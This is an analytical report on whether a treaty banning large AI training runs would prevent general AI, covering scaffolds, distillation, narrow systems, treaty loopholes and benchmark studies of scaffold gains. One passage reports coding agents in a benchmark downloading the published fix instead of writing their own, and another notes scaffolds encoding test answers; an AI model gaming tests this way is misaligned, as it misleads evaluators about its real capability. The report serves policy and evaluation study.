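# Would a ban on large training runs stop general AI? Scaffolding, distillation and narrow systems

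## What a training ban stops and what it leaves running

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Some researchers and politicians want governments to prevent one or both, at least until someone can show how to build them safely. Many of their proposals rest on a training ban, which prohibits training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation, called the threshold. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication on a chip.

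Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose such a ban as a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a critical size. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill from US Congress members Sanders and Casar, would outlaw systems based on what they can do rather than how much computation went into training them. Developers had trained an estimated 30 or so models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, and OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first.

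A training ban blocks one way of making AI more capable. Whether it prevents AGI depends on how far developers could get with the methods it still allows.

### How developers make a model and put it to work

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and anyone with a file of all the weights has the model. Training sets the weights. A computer runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of operations the computer performs in this process.

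The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into stages. In pre-training, developers feed a network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task. When the data is text, the network usually learns to predict what comes next. Because the text covers subjects as varied as contract law, cookery and organic chemistry, a network that gets good at prediction learns something about all of them.

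Post-training adapts the base model through further, usually smaller, training runs. Developers may continue training it on material from one field, such as radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. People can judge the outputs, but in mathematics and programming a computer often can too, by checking the answer or running the code.

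Inference is running a finished model. A user can often get better work from the same weights by using more inference for each answer. Reasoning systems do this by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until it reaches the grinder, and stays dry until it drowns. A system that answered immediately proposed a sugar cube, while one that first worked through candidates, including a pencil and a candle, arrived at the coffee bean. Some of that skill comes from training, because developers also use training compute to teach models to reason.

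A scaffold is software around a model that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It can include a web browser, memory, prompts, a program that checks results, and several copies of the model working together. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combined several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. With a suitable scaffold, a model can work as an agent, pursuing a goal through many steps and using tools with much less human help.

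In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The method can be very cheap. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which researchers fine-tuned a highly capable model on as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. They also note that because a student needs a teacher, distillation spreads existing ability and cannot directly produce a model more capable than the best existing one.

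A narrow system, such as a chess engine or a program that reads mammograms, does one task or works in one field. General capability means competence across most cognitive tasks, including tasks that nobody built the system for. Writers draw the line between the two in different places. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt it to several problems, such as how proteins interact or where small molecules bind. By the stricter standard of competence across most cognitive tasks, it is narrow, since it cannot do unrelated work such as drafting a contract.

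### Why the drafters aim at training

Large training runs are expensive and hard to hide. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. MIRI notes that the chip supply chain is narrow, with NVIDIA designing most of the chips and TSMC making them on machines that only ASML builds. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is possible because AI chips are costly and specialised and a frontier run needs thousands of them, so governments can find the chips, track new ones from the factory and check how their owners use them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds the possibility of building the limit into the hardware, so that a large cluster could exceed a set amount of computation only with authorisation. Nobody has a comparable way to control software, because anyone can copy it.

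The other reason is that scaling up training has worked. Bengio and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's advances to larger training runs. With bigger networks, more data and more computation, developers got models that were better at many things at once. If general capability came mostly from larger runs, limiting their size would limit general capability.

According to the same authors, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra inference. This weakens the case for a limit on training, but large runs still matter. Developers apply both techniques to a base model that a large run produced, teaching a model to reason takes training compute of its own, and bigger pre-training runs still bring improvements. However, the size of a training run alone is no longer a reliable guide to a system's capability.

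### What remains on the first day

A ban forbids future training runs but leaves existing models in place. Scher and colleagues intend this, because they want people to keep the AI applications they already have. Companies could go on selling access to their models. Open weights, which are model parameters that a developer has published for anyone to download, would stay on every machine that holds a copy, and no authority could recall them. Engineers would keep their knowledge, and unless the ban also restricted research, they could continue to make algorithmic progress by finding better methods and data that lower the training compute needed for a given capability.

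A training ban would also leave the chips in place, and running a model takes a small fraction of the chips needed to train it. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay on what happens when a rule caps training compute, roughly guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and takes about 8 to run. On those numbers, the cluster that trained GPT-4 could run about 1,250 copies at once. Even if the guess is wrong by a factor of several, the cluster could still run hundreds.

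The mismatch also grows with model size. Developers usually give a larger network proportionally more data, so training a model three times as large takes about nine times the compute, with three times the operations per example and three times as many examples. Running it takes only about three times the compute. The bigger the last lawful models are, the more copies their owners can run on the hardware left over from training.

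How capable those models would be depends on the date of the ban. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, updated its measurements in November 2026 by testing public models on work relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that frontier models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment. METR's staff scored evaluations designed by AI and found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

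A ban would freeze models at this level, not at the level of 2023 chatbots. The length of tasks that models can handle doubles a little over three times a year, so if the pace holds, a ban that begins a year later would start with models that can handle tasks about ten times as long.

Some people think AI has already reached AGI, or nearly has. On 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The poor results on judgment are evidence against that, at least if general capability means competence across most cognitive tasks. If Brockman is right, a training ban comes too late to prevent general AI and can only hold back what comes after it.

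### Stopping, delaying or changing the form

A ban on large training runs stops general AI if nobody reaches general capability while the ban lasts. For that to happen, the permitted ways of improving a system must stop producing gains before any system reaches that level, or the ban must cover them too.

A ban on large training runs delays general AI if the permitted methods are slower but still lead there, or if the ban lapses and developers pick up where they left off. Delay can be the goal. Scher and colleagues ask for one, possibly decades long, so that people can work out how to build ASI safely. How long a temporary ban delays progress depends on what happens when it ends, and the essay from AI Impacts sets out two simplified models. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a five-year ban delays everything by five years. In the other, developers jump to roughly where they would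 have been without the ban, so there is almost no delay.

According to the essay, the truth lies somewhere in between, and there are reasons to doubt a full catch-up. A team will do a 10²⁸ FLOP run better if it did a 10²⁷ FLOP run the year before. Without new models, developers also have less revenue, less investment and weaker AI to help with research. A sudden jump also requires that the ban end abruptly or that developers find a way around it. It would not happen if governments raised the ceiling in steps.

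The remaining possibility is that the ban changes the form in which general AI arrives, whether on time or late. It might be an existing model with an elaborate scaffold and heavy computation on every answer, or a collection of specialised programs with software that passes work between them, rather than one very large new model. The difference matters to anyone drafting a rule because a giant training run is conspicuous enough for inspectors to look for. A system of this other sort would run on chips that people may lawfully use, would be expensive each time someone used it, and might become generally capable without a clear date when it did so.

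The AI Impacts piece argues that a cap on training probably would not divert much effort into better algorithms, because research staff and money do not move easily between the two kinds of work, and a lab that could have made faster algorithmic progress would already have done so. The argument is reasonable, but it uses GPT-4 as its reference point, and the rise of reasoning systems since then suggests that developers do shift their effort when the returns change.

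Evidence for one of these outcomes can easily be mistaken for evidence of another. If a new scaffold raises an old model's score on some test, that shows improvement continuing after training has ended. This result fits a ban that fails, but it fits equally well a ban that holds because the gains level off after the second or third such scaffold.

The broadest reason to doubt any partial ban comes from *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009). Its technological completion conjecture is that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. If so, limiting one method would at most delay the result. The conjecture doesn't specify how long this would take, though, and a legislature has to think in years or decades.

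Over that period, the outcome depends on four routes that need no run above the threshold. Developers can add scaffolds and extra inference to an existing model, though it is uncertain how far better use can make up for fixed weights. They can distil existing models into smaller ones, which may inherit the teacher's general competence or only its performance on familiar kinds of test. They can have a model produce solutions, train on the ones that pass a check, and repeat the cycle in runs too small for the rule to cover. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has brought gains mainly in coding and mathematics, where a computer can do the checking. This loop may therefore stall on work that only a person can judge. Developers can also build many narrow systems, each lawful on its own, and connect them. Algorithmic progress strengthens all four routes because each year the ban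 lasts, it raises what a developer can get from a run just below the threshold.

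## Reading a ban's text for what it permits

The wording of a ban determines how much room it leaves for these four routes. The most detailed draft is the agreement Scher and colleagues published on 18 November 2025. Its fifteen articles are written as a treaty, and notes after each one explain the drafters' choices. Only the articles would bind governments, and in several places the notes go further than the articles. The drafters call their numbers best guesses, which governments would need to study before adopting.

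### Limits on computation and chips

Article IV prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit all its training code and data in advance, with an estimate of the computation, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the site. The inspectors also check that the code uses only methods on a list kept by the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would administer the agreement. The agency can also ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if it finds worrying abilities. Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no approval and doesn't have to tell anyone.

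Scher and colleagues set the ceiling below what leading developers had already used. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because they expect better methods to get more out of the same computation. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which also set limits below what states already had. However, that treaty made the naval powers scrap dozens of warships, while the AI agreement leaves existing models in use.

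The limit on further training is tighter for existing models. The drafters classify any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, and Article IV prohibits post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, about 3% of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. The drafters explain in the notes that governments can't recall open weights but can stop people from modifying them on a large scale.

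The agreement also limits hardware. Article V requires owners to keep any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it. The H100 is an NVIDIA AI chip, and the drafters measure other chips in "H100-equivalents". Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, have a fast enough connection or work together on the same job. Owners can keep smaller sets anywhere without monitoring.

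The number 16 comes from a calculation of computing time. One H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. The drafters assume that a developer would double the speed by using 8-bit numbers but keep the chips busy only half the time, so the average speed stays the same. At that rate, 10²² FLOP takes about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, or two years. The same calculation gives the other entries in this table.

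| Training compute | What applies above this level | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | Under 2 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training | 73 days | About 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years | Just under 3 hours |

Scher and colleagues conclude that people with undeclared chips could reach the lowest threshold but would find the highest one somewhat impractical. The middle row is less reassuring, because a cluster that no inspector visits could do as much post-training in ten weeks as the agreement allows in a single run. The owner would still break the law by going past 10²² without approval, but the authorities would need a way other than inspection to find out. At the largest sites, a prohibited run takes an afternoon, so the drafters want continuous monitoring there.

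### What counts towards a limit

The agreement limits each training run but has no rule for adding runs together. Suppose a company trains an old model twice, using 6 × 10²² FLOP each time. Each run is below the cap of 10²³, but the total is above it. An inspector could argue that the two runs are one, because the agreement defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" and includes large searches over training settings and repeated rounds of self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself. The company's lawyer could answer that the drafters wrote "run" when they could have written "model".

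Above 10²² FLOP, this ambiguity may not matter much, because inspectors see every run and can refuse the next one. Below that level, developers don't have to report runs, so inspectors can't add up their compute. Ten unreported runs could total nearly 10²³ FLOP. How much a model would gain from them depends on whether small rounds of training keep improving it.

In distillation, the computation a teacher uses to write examples apparently doesn't count, because only a process that optimises parameters is a training run, and writing examples is inference. The student's own training does count. If the student is a new network, that training is pre-training, because it sets the network's parameters for the first time, and the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer who wants to carry an old model's abilities forward can therefore use ten times as much computation to train a new student on the old model's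 outputs as to train the old model further. The drafters probably didn't intend this.

The result is different for reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues name it as a form of training, so the natural reading is that the computation a model uses for its practice attempts counts, since those attempts are part of the process that changes its parameters. The computation used to write worked solutions would therefore count towards the limit if the model wrote them during its own training, but not if another model had written them a month earlier.

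For training runs above 10²² FLOP, inspectors can see when another model wrote the training data, and the Technical Body can refuse the run or leave the technique off its approved list. Smaller runs don't get this check, and the fine-tuning on 1,000 examples that Bengio and colleagues describe would almost certainly fall far below 10²² FLOP.

### Scaffolds and the use of old models

A scaffold doesn't change a model's parameters, so none of the training thresholds apply to it. The list of approved techniques doesn't apply either, because it covers only training runs above 10²² FLOP. That leaves Article VIII, which restricts research.

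Article VIII would restrict four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored facilities or evade the thresholds, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and better AI chip designs. The Technical Body would class each project as controlled or banned. Controlled projects could continue under monitoring. Governments would have to prohibit banned research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it.

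The first of these categories concerns methods for *training*, so it seems to leave out scaffolds. Article II supports this reading, because its definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. In the notes to Article VIII, however, the drafters write that the ban must cover all research that might make AI more capable, including advances in inference algorithms. The articles would therefore allow research into better ways for a model to plan, check its work and try again, but the notes would prohibit it.

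A government that wanted to ban such research could find some support in the articles. Article VIII covers research that "would materially advance toward ASI", and the four categories are examples of it. The Technical Body can also change the boundaries, and its director can do so immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would pose a security risk. But the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has a differently worded Article VIII. This version puts restrictions on improvements to "methods used to create frontier models, as defined in Article II". If the same definition applies there, the research ban doesn't cover prompting either.

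Even if the notes prevailed, they would restrict only research on scaffolds, and people often build scaffolds without doing research. A company that connects a model to its accounts and adds a step to check the totals has built one. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce a research ban partly because few people do frontier work, perhaps 5,000 at the top AI companies. They also cite an estimate of 47 million professional software developers worldwide. If an important scaffold could come from ordinary product work, the number of people a ban would have to cover is much closer to 47 million.

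The drafters acknowledge this problem in the notes to Article XIII, on reviews by the Technical Body, where they observe that someone could discover a prompting method that makes an old AI perform much better on a critical test. But Article XIII gives the Technical Body the power to test models that developers create through declared training under the agreement, which doesn't include old models. The reviews can lead to changes in the thresholds, the cluster limit, the checks on chip use and the research restrictions. Lowering a training threshold would not affect an old model that a new prompt had improved.

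The agreement sets no limit on how much computation people spend on each answer from an existing model, or on how many copies they run. But they can only do this on a large scale in monitored clusters, whose operators must accept inspectors, cameras or sensors, and must switch the chips off if nobody can verify what the chips are doing. Clusters of 16 H100s or fewer aren't monitored. If GPT-4 runs on about 8 chips, which is the rough guess quoted earlier, a 16-chip cluster could run two copies of a model that size.

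Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. They considered this tolerable because, as of August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to such research. That judgment is now more than a year old, and the risk from running frontier models is harder to dismiss now that they can finish week-long tasks. They also say that once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could automate much of AI development, governments would need more invasive controls that cover inference as well as training.

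Article I prohibits developing superintelligence "by any means", which would include adding a scaffold. But Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and AGI wouldn't necessarily qualify. The drafters want to stop progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, but they rely on the training limits and research restrictions to do it. A company that reached human-level ability by adding a scaffold to an old model might not violate any of the articles.

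### Exemptions for narrow systems

Scher and colleagues want people to keep developing AI for particular uses. Article VIII encourages application-specific research that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities", such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. Article IV lets the Technical Body exempt activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology from the ordinary training rules. An exempt project could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, unless the United States or China vetoed it. The ceiling is therefore absolute only for systems that the Technical Body considers general or doesn't consider safe.

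The article gives no test for whether a project advances general capability, and some of its own examples are hard to classify. It lists scientific discovery as an application, next to medical diagnosis and industrial automation. Scientific discovery includes predicting the properties of alloys, and a program that does this is clearly narrow. But a developer could also describe a system that reads papers in any science, proposes hypotheses and plans experiments as a tool for scientific discovery, and that system has much of what people mean by general capability. Experts already disagree about how to classify AlphaFold 3, which is far more specialised than such a system.

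The agreement also has no provision about combining narrow systems. The Technical Body would consider each application for an exemption separately. A company could link twenty exempt systems with ordinary software that passed work between them, and it wouldn't need approval because this would not be a training run. The Technical Body could withdraw exemptions or widen the research restrictions, but someone would first have to notice that the combination could do more than the separate systems.

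### Why the drafters restrict research as well

MIRI describes limits on large runs as a solid start but not enough on their own, because algorithmic progress would continue. Scher and colleagues worry about that progress.

The drafters estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, so governments would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. If that continued, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor them, and think it would be wrong to try.

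Progress can also come in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They are especially concerned about innovations that make much better use of inference or fine-tuning, because these could come with little warning, whereas steady progress would at least give governments time to see the agreement weakening.

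Finally, someone might find an approach to AI other than deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The drafters expect that such an approach would need far fewer chips, so a limit on large training runs might not affect it. They also note that current AI needs much more data to learn than a person does, which suggests that more efficient methods exist.

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea. Their main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing AI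 algorithms would raise the same question in a field where far more people already know how to do the work.

The drafters believe the scheme would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in November 2025, but they warn in their abstract that new capabilities or development methods could make it less effective. Later in the paper they acknowledge the concern that the plan depends too much on the current approach to AI, in which progress takes a lot of computation. They see early signs that this is changing, and cite OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models as an example. OpenAI had released the first of those models more than a year before the drafters published the agreement, so the development they thought might undermine it was already well under way.

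The drafters also considered a stricter plan, in which governments would destroy existing chips or stop the production of new ones. This would have slowed progress through scaffolds as well as through training, because a scaffold that makes thousands of calls to a model needs chips to run on. They rejected it, so allowing old models to run is a deliberate compromise, and a government that thought scaffolds more dangerous than the drafters did could reasonably choose differently.

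### How other proposals differ

A 2023 draft treaty for a global compute cap has the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, but it bans possessing and using systems above that level as well as developing them. Taken literally, it would have removed from service most or all of the 50 to 100 models that Scher and colleagues counted. The treaty also prohibits AGI at any level of computation. Its drafters recognised that new prompting techniques would reduce the computation needed for a dangerous system, and they provided for a yearly review of the threshold but did not restrict research.

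In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a much higher training ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. He would also limit how fast a system can run, to 10²⁰ operations per second. The MIRI agreement has no such direct limit on inference. But Aguirre's limit is loose, since it equals the full speed of roughly 100,000 H100s, and a company could run a very elaborate scaffold on far fewer.

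*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. It would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can break out of the environment their operators run them in. These rules concern what a system does, so they could apply to an old model with a new scaffold.

A moratorium on data centres stops companies from building new sites, but in its simplest form it lets the owners of existing sites train or run whatever they like. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could still complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI ceiling, in about four months. But a moratorium would eventually make computing power scarce for every purpose, including heavy inference.

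| Proposal | What it prohibits | What it permits | A scaffold on an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, post-training above 10²³, and research into better general training methods | Running existing models, approved smaller runs, narrow applications | Lawful under the articles, though the notes would ban research on it |
| 2023 draft treaty | Developing, possessing or using systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any AGI | Smaller systems, with safeguards above 10²¹ FLOP | Lawful if the model is below the ceiling and the result falls short of AGI |
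| *Keep the Future Human* | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP and running above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Systems within both limits, subject to other safety rules | Lawful within the limit on running speed |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, AI that improves AI, and AI that can escape its environment | Other AI, under licence | Lawful unless the system does something on the prohibited list |
| Data-centre moratorium | Building new data centres | Training and running models at existing sites | Lawful |

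The Sanders and Casar bill would also cover scaffolded systems, because it bans systems based on what they can do. Scher and colleagues would have preferred that kind of rule, but they based theirs on computation because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. This objection is weaker for an old model with a new scaffold, since an inspector can test the combined system directly, but only after someone has built it.

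## Measuring what scaffolds and extra inference add to a fixed model

If an inspector tested an old model with a new scaffold, the result would depend on how far a model can improve through better use, without any change to its weights. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure this improvement, mostly to work out how dangerous a model might become after its release. Their measurements also matter for a training ban, because a limit on training runs doesn't affect this kind of improvement.

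### Expressing an improvement as training compute

A scaffold that adds ten points to a maths score is hard to compare with a prompt that adds six points to a reading score. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement.

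To calculate it, researchers take a model that used training compute C and measure its score with the improvement in place. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a plain model of the same family would need to reach that score. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the ratio:

CEG = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means the improved model does as well as a plain model trained with five times as much computation.

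Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running experiments, for cases in which a small model with an improvement beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the computation used to train the two models then gives a lower bound on the gain from the improvement. One case was Toolformer, a language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Toolformer has 6.7 billion parameters. On questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those questions was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20 times. The table gives one example from each of the five categories they used.

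| Category | Example | Estimated gain | One-time training cost, as a share of the original run | Inference cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that plans, tries and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
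| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on maths | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the reviewed techniques had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Epoch AI, a research group that took part in the study, gives a typical range of 5 to 30 in a summary with the same title.

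Several of these techniques involve a little more training, so a ban might catch them. Toolformer's further training used about 0.1% as much compute as training its base model. The same proportion for DeepSeek-V3 would be about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level at which the MIRI agreement requires approval. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, it would be 10²³ FLOP, equal to the agreement's cap on post-training. The prompting and scaffolding techniques in the table need no training, and whoever runs the model supplies the extra compute.

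An estimated gain of 20 on one kind of question is less useful than 20 times the training compute, which would make the model better at almost everything. Toolformer, for example, was better at arithmetic because it had a calculator. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 at that task and none on many other language tests.

Some of the gains are also overstated because of the models used for comparison. The definition assumes that developers trained the plain model as efficiently as possible, but GPT-3 was much too large for the amount of text it learned from, by standards developers adopted two years later. A better-designed plain model would have matched Toolformer with less computation, so the true gain is smaller.

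The same rise in score also equals a larger multiple of training compute near the top of a test. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve as training compute grows. On a simple curve of this kind that runs from 0 to 100%, if going from 50% to 55% takes twice the compute, going from 90% to 95% takes about 13 times the compute. A scaffold that adds five points would therefore count as a gain of 2 in the first case and 13 in the second. If the curve levels off at 80%, no amount of training compute matches a scaffold that reaches 85%, so the gain is undefined.

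Finally, the gains from different techniques can't simply be multiplied together. A calculator and a step-by-step prompt both help a model avoid arithmetic mistakes, so a model that has one gains less from the other. Davidson and colleagues found examples of researchers combining techniques successfully, but left open how large the total gain could become. For a ban that lasts years, that total matters more than the estimated gain from any one technique.

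### How much difference a scaffold makes

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that rules focused on the model become less effective as more progress comes from elsewhere. "Inference gain" is improvement from spending more computation on each answer, "systems gain" is improvement from scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow use, and "asset gain" is improvement from giving a model something its developers lacked, such as classified data or specialised equipment. As an example of systems gain, they cite Big Sleep, in which Google connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw.

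Recent measurements of systems gain disagree sharply. Some of the largest differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% under the official scaffold and 38.3% under OpenAI's own, where it wrote a sixth as much text. The official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long, whereas OpenAI's scaffold summarised them.

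The pattern continued with a stronger model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning, at a lower total cost. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

These differences are huge, but they don't show that an old model would improve much during a ban. OpenAI already kept the reasoning and summarised long records in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so the test had been run without features that ordinary users already had. Predicting growth under a ban requires comparing the best scaffold people have now with the best one they could build later.

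Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the scaffold, or harness, often matters more than the choice among leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests agents on changes to the code of real software projects, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other under a standard scaffold. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, from that scaffold to Anthropic's Claude Code raised its score from 45.9% to 55.4%. In another comparison they cite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% under one scaffold and 34% under another.

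Starace (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* and published the predictions before collecting the data. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks such as finding facts on the web and reading files. Starace gave five models the same questions under three scaffolds. The first was a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. The second split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before starting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst.

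That figure excludes runs that a software fault spoiled, and counting those runs as wrong answers lowers it to 14 points. The simple loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, and Starace turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. A scaffold that makes a model plan may add less when the model already reasons before acting, as leading models now usually do.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026). They point out that most comparisons run each model only once under each scaffold, even though scores from ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, another test of software repair, can differ by up to 6 points. Some comparisons also connect one scaffold to the test badly. In a study they cite, the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

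Liu and Han ran seven models under Claude Code and two open-source scaffolds, and repeated runs with nothing changed to see how much scores varied by chance. No scaffold was consistently best. On the larger of their two sets of tasks, they could show that eight of the twelve differences between pairs of scaffolds were at most 5 points. Switching scaffolds changed the result on about 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. The scaffold mattered more with some models. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with one model, and 14 points above one of them with another model.

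In early runs with web access, most of the agents powered by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix for the bug instead of writing their own. Because this would have given a false result, Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the agents off from the internet.

Other tests with well-built scaffolds gave similar results. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that, with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the specialised products did no better than METR's own simple scaffolds. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gave three models 36 long AI research tasks. For each model, the best score from three attempts differed by at most 0.035 across three scaffolds. But in *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office-style tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92% of tasks under one scaffold and 70% under another, while GLM-5.1's pass rate varied by less than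 a point across all four scaffolds.

Much of the disagreement comes from what people compare. A model can lose most of its ability with a poor scaffold, but two good general-purpose scaffolds usually differ by a few points. Liu and Han cite a result that is closer to the conditions of a ban than these comparisons are. With the model held fixed, 35 successive releases of one coding scaffold brought no significant gain in score, though they nearly doubled the amount of text the model processed. This is evidence that gains from scaffolds level off, at least for general coding scaffolds, which have already been developed extensively.

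Scaffolds designed for a particular task may have more room to improve performance. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative evidence that specialist scaffolds can beat a generalist one. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, compared an agent that used the same scaffold everywhere with one whose scaffold he had designed for ARC-AGI-3. The specialised agent stayed ahead, even with GPT-5.6 Sol, although its scaffold contained no extra rules or solutions. The general agent's instructions already explained the convention for restarting a game, but the model didn't use this information reliably. Having a short program decide when to restart closed 34% to 60% of the gap.

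In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write scaffolds for a weaker model, giving each builder 5% of the questions from four tests about what people know and believe. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score on the full set from 0.49 to 0.91. Most of the gain came from moving work into ordinary code, sorting questions by type and enforcing the format of answers. On one test, the builders found rules that could produce nearly all the answers. A scaffold with such rules contains a solution to that test and would not help on a different kind of problem.

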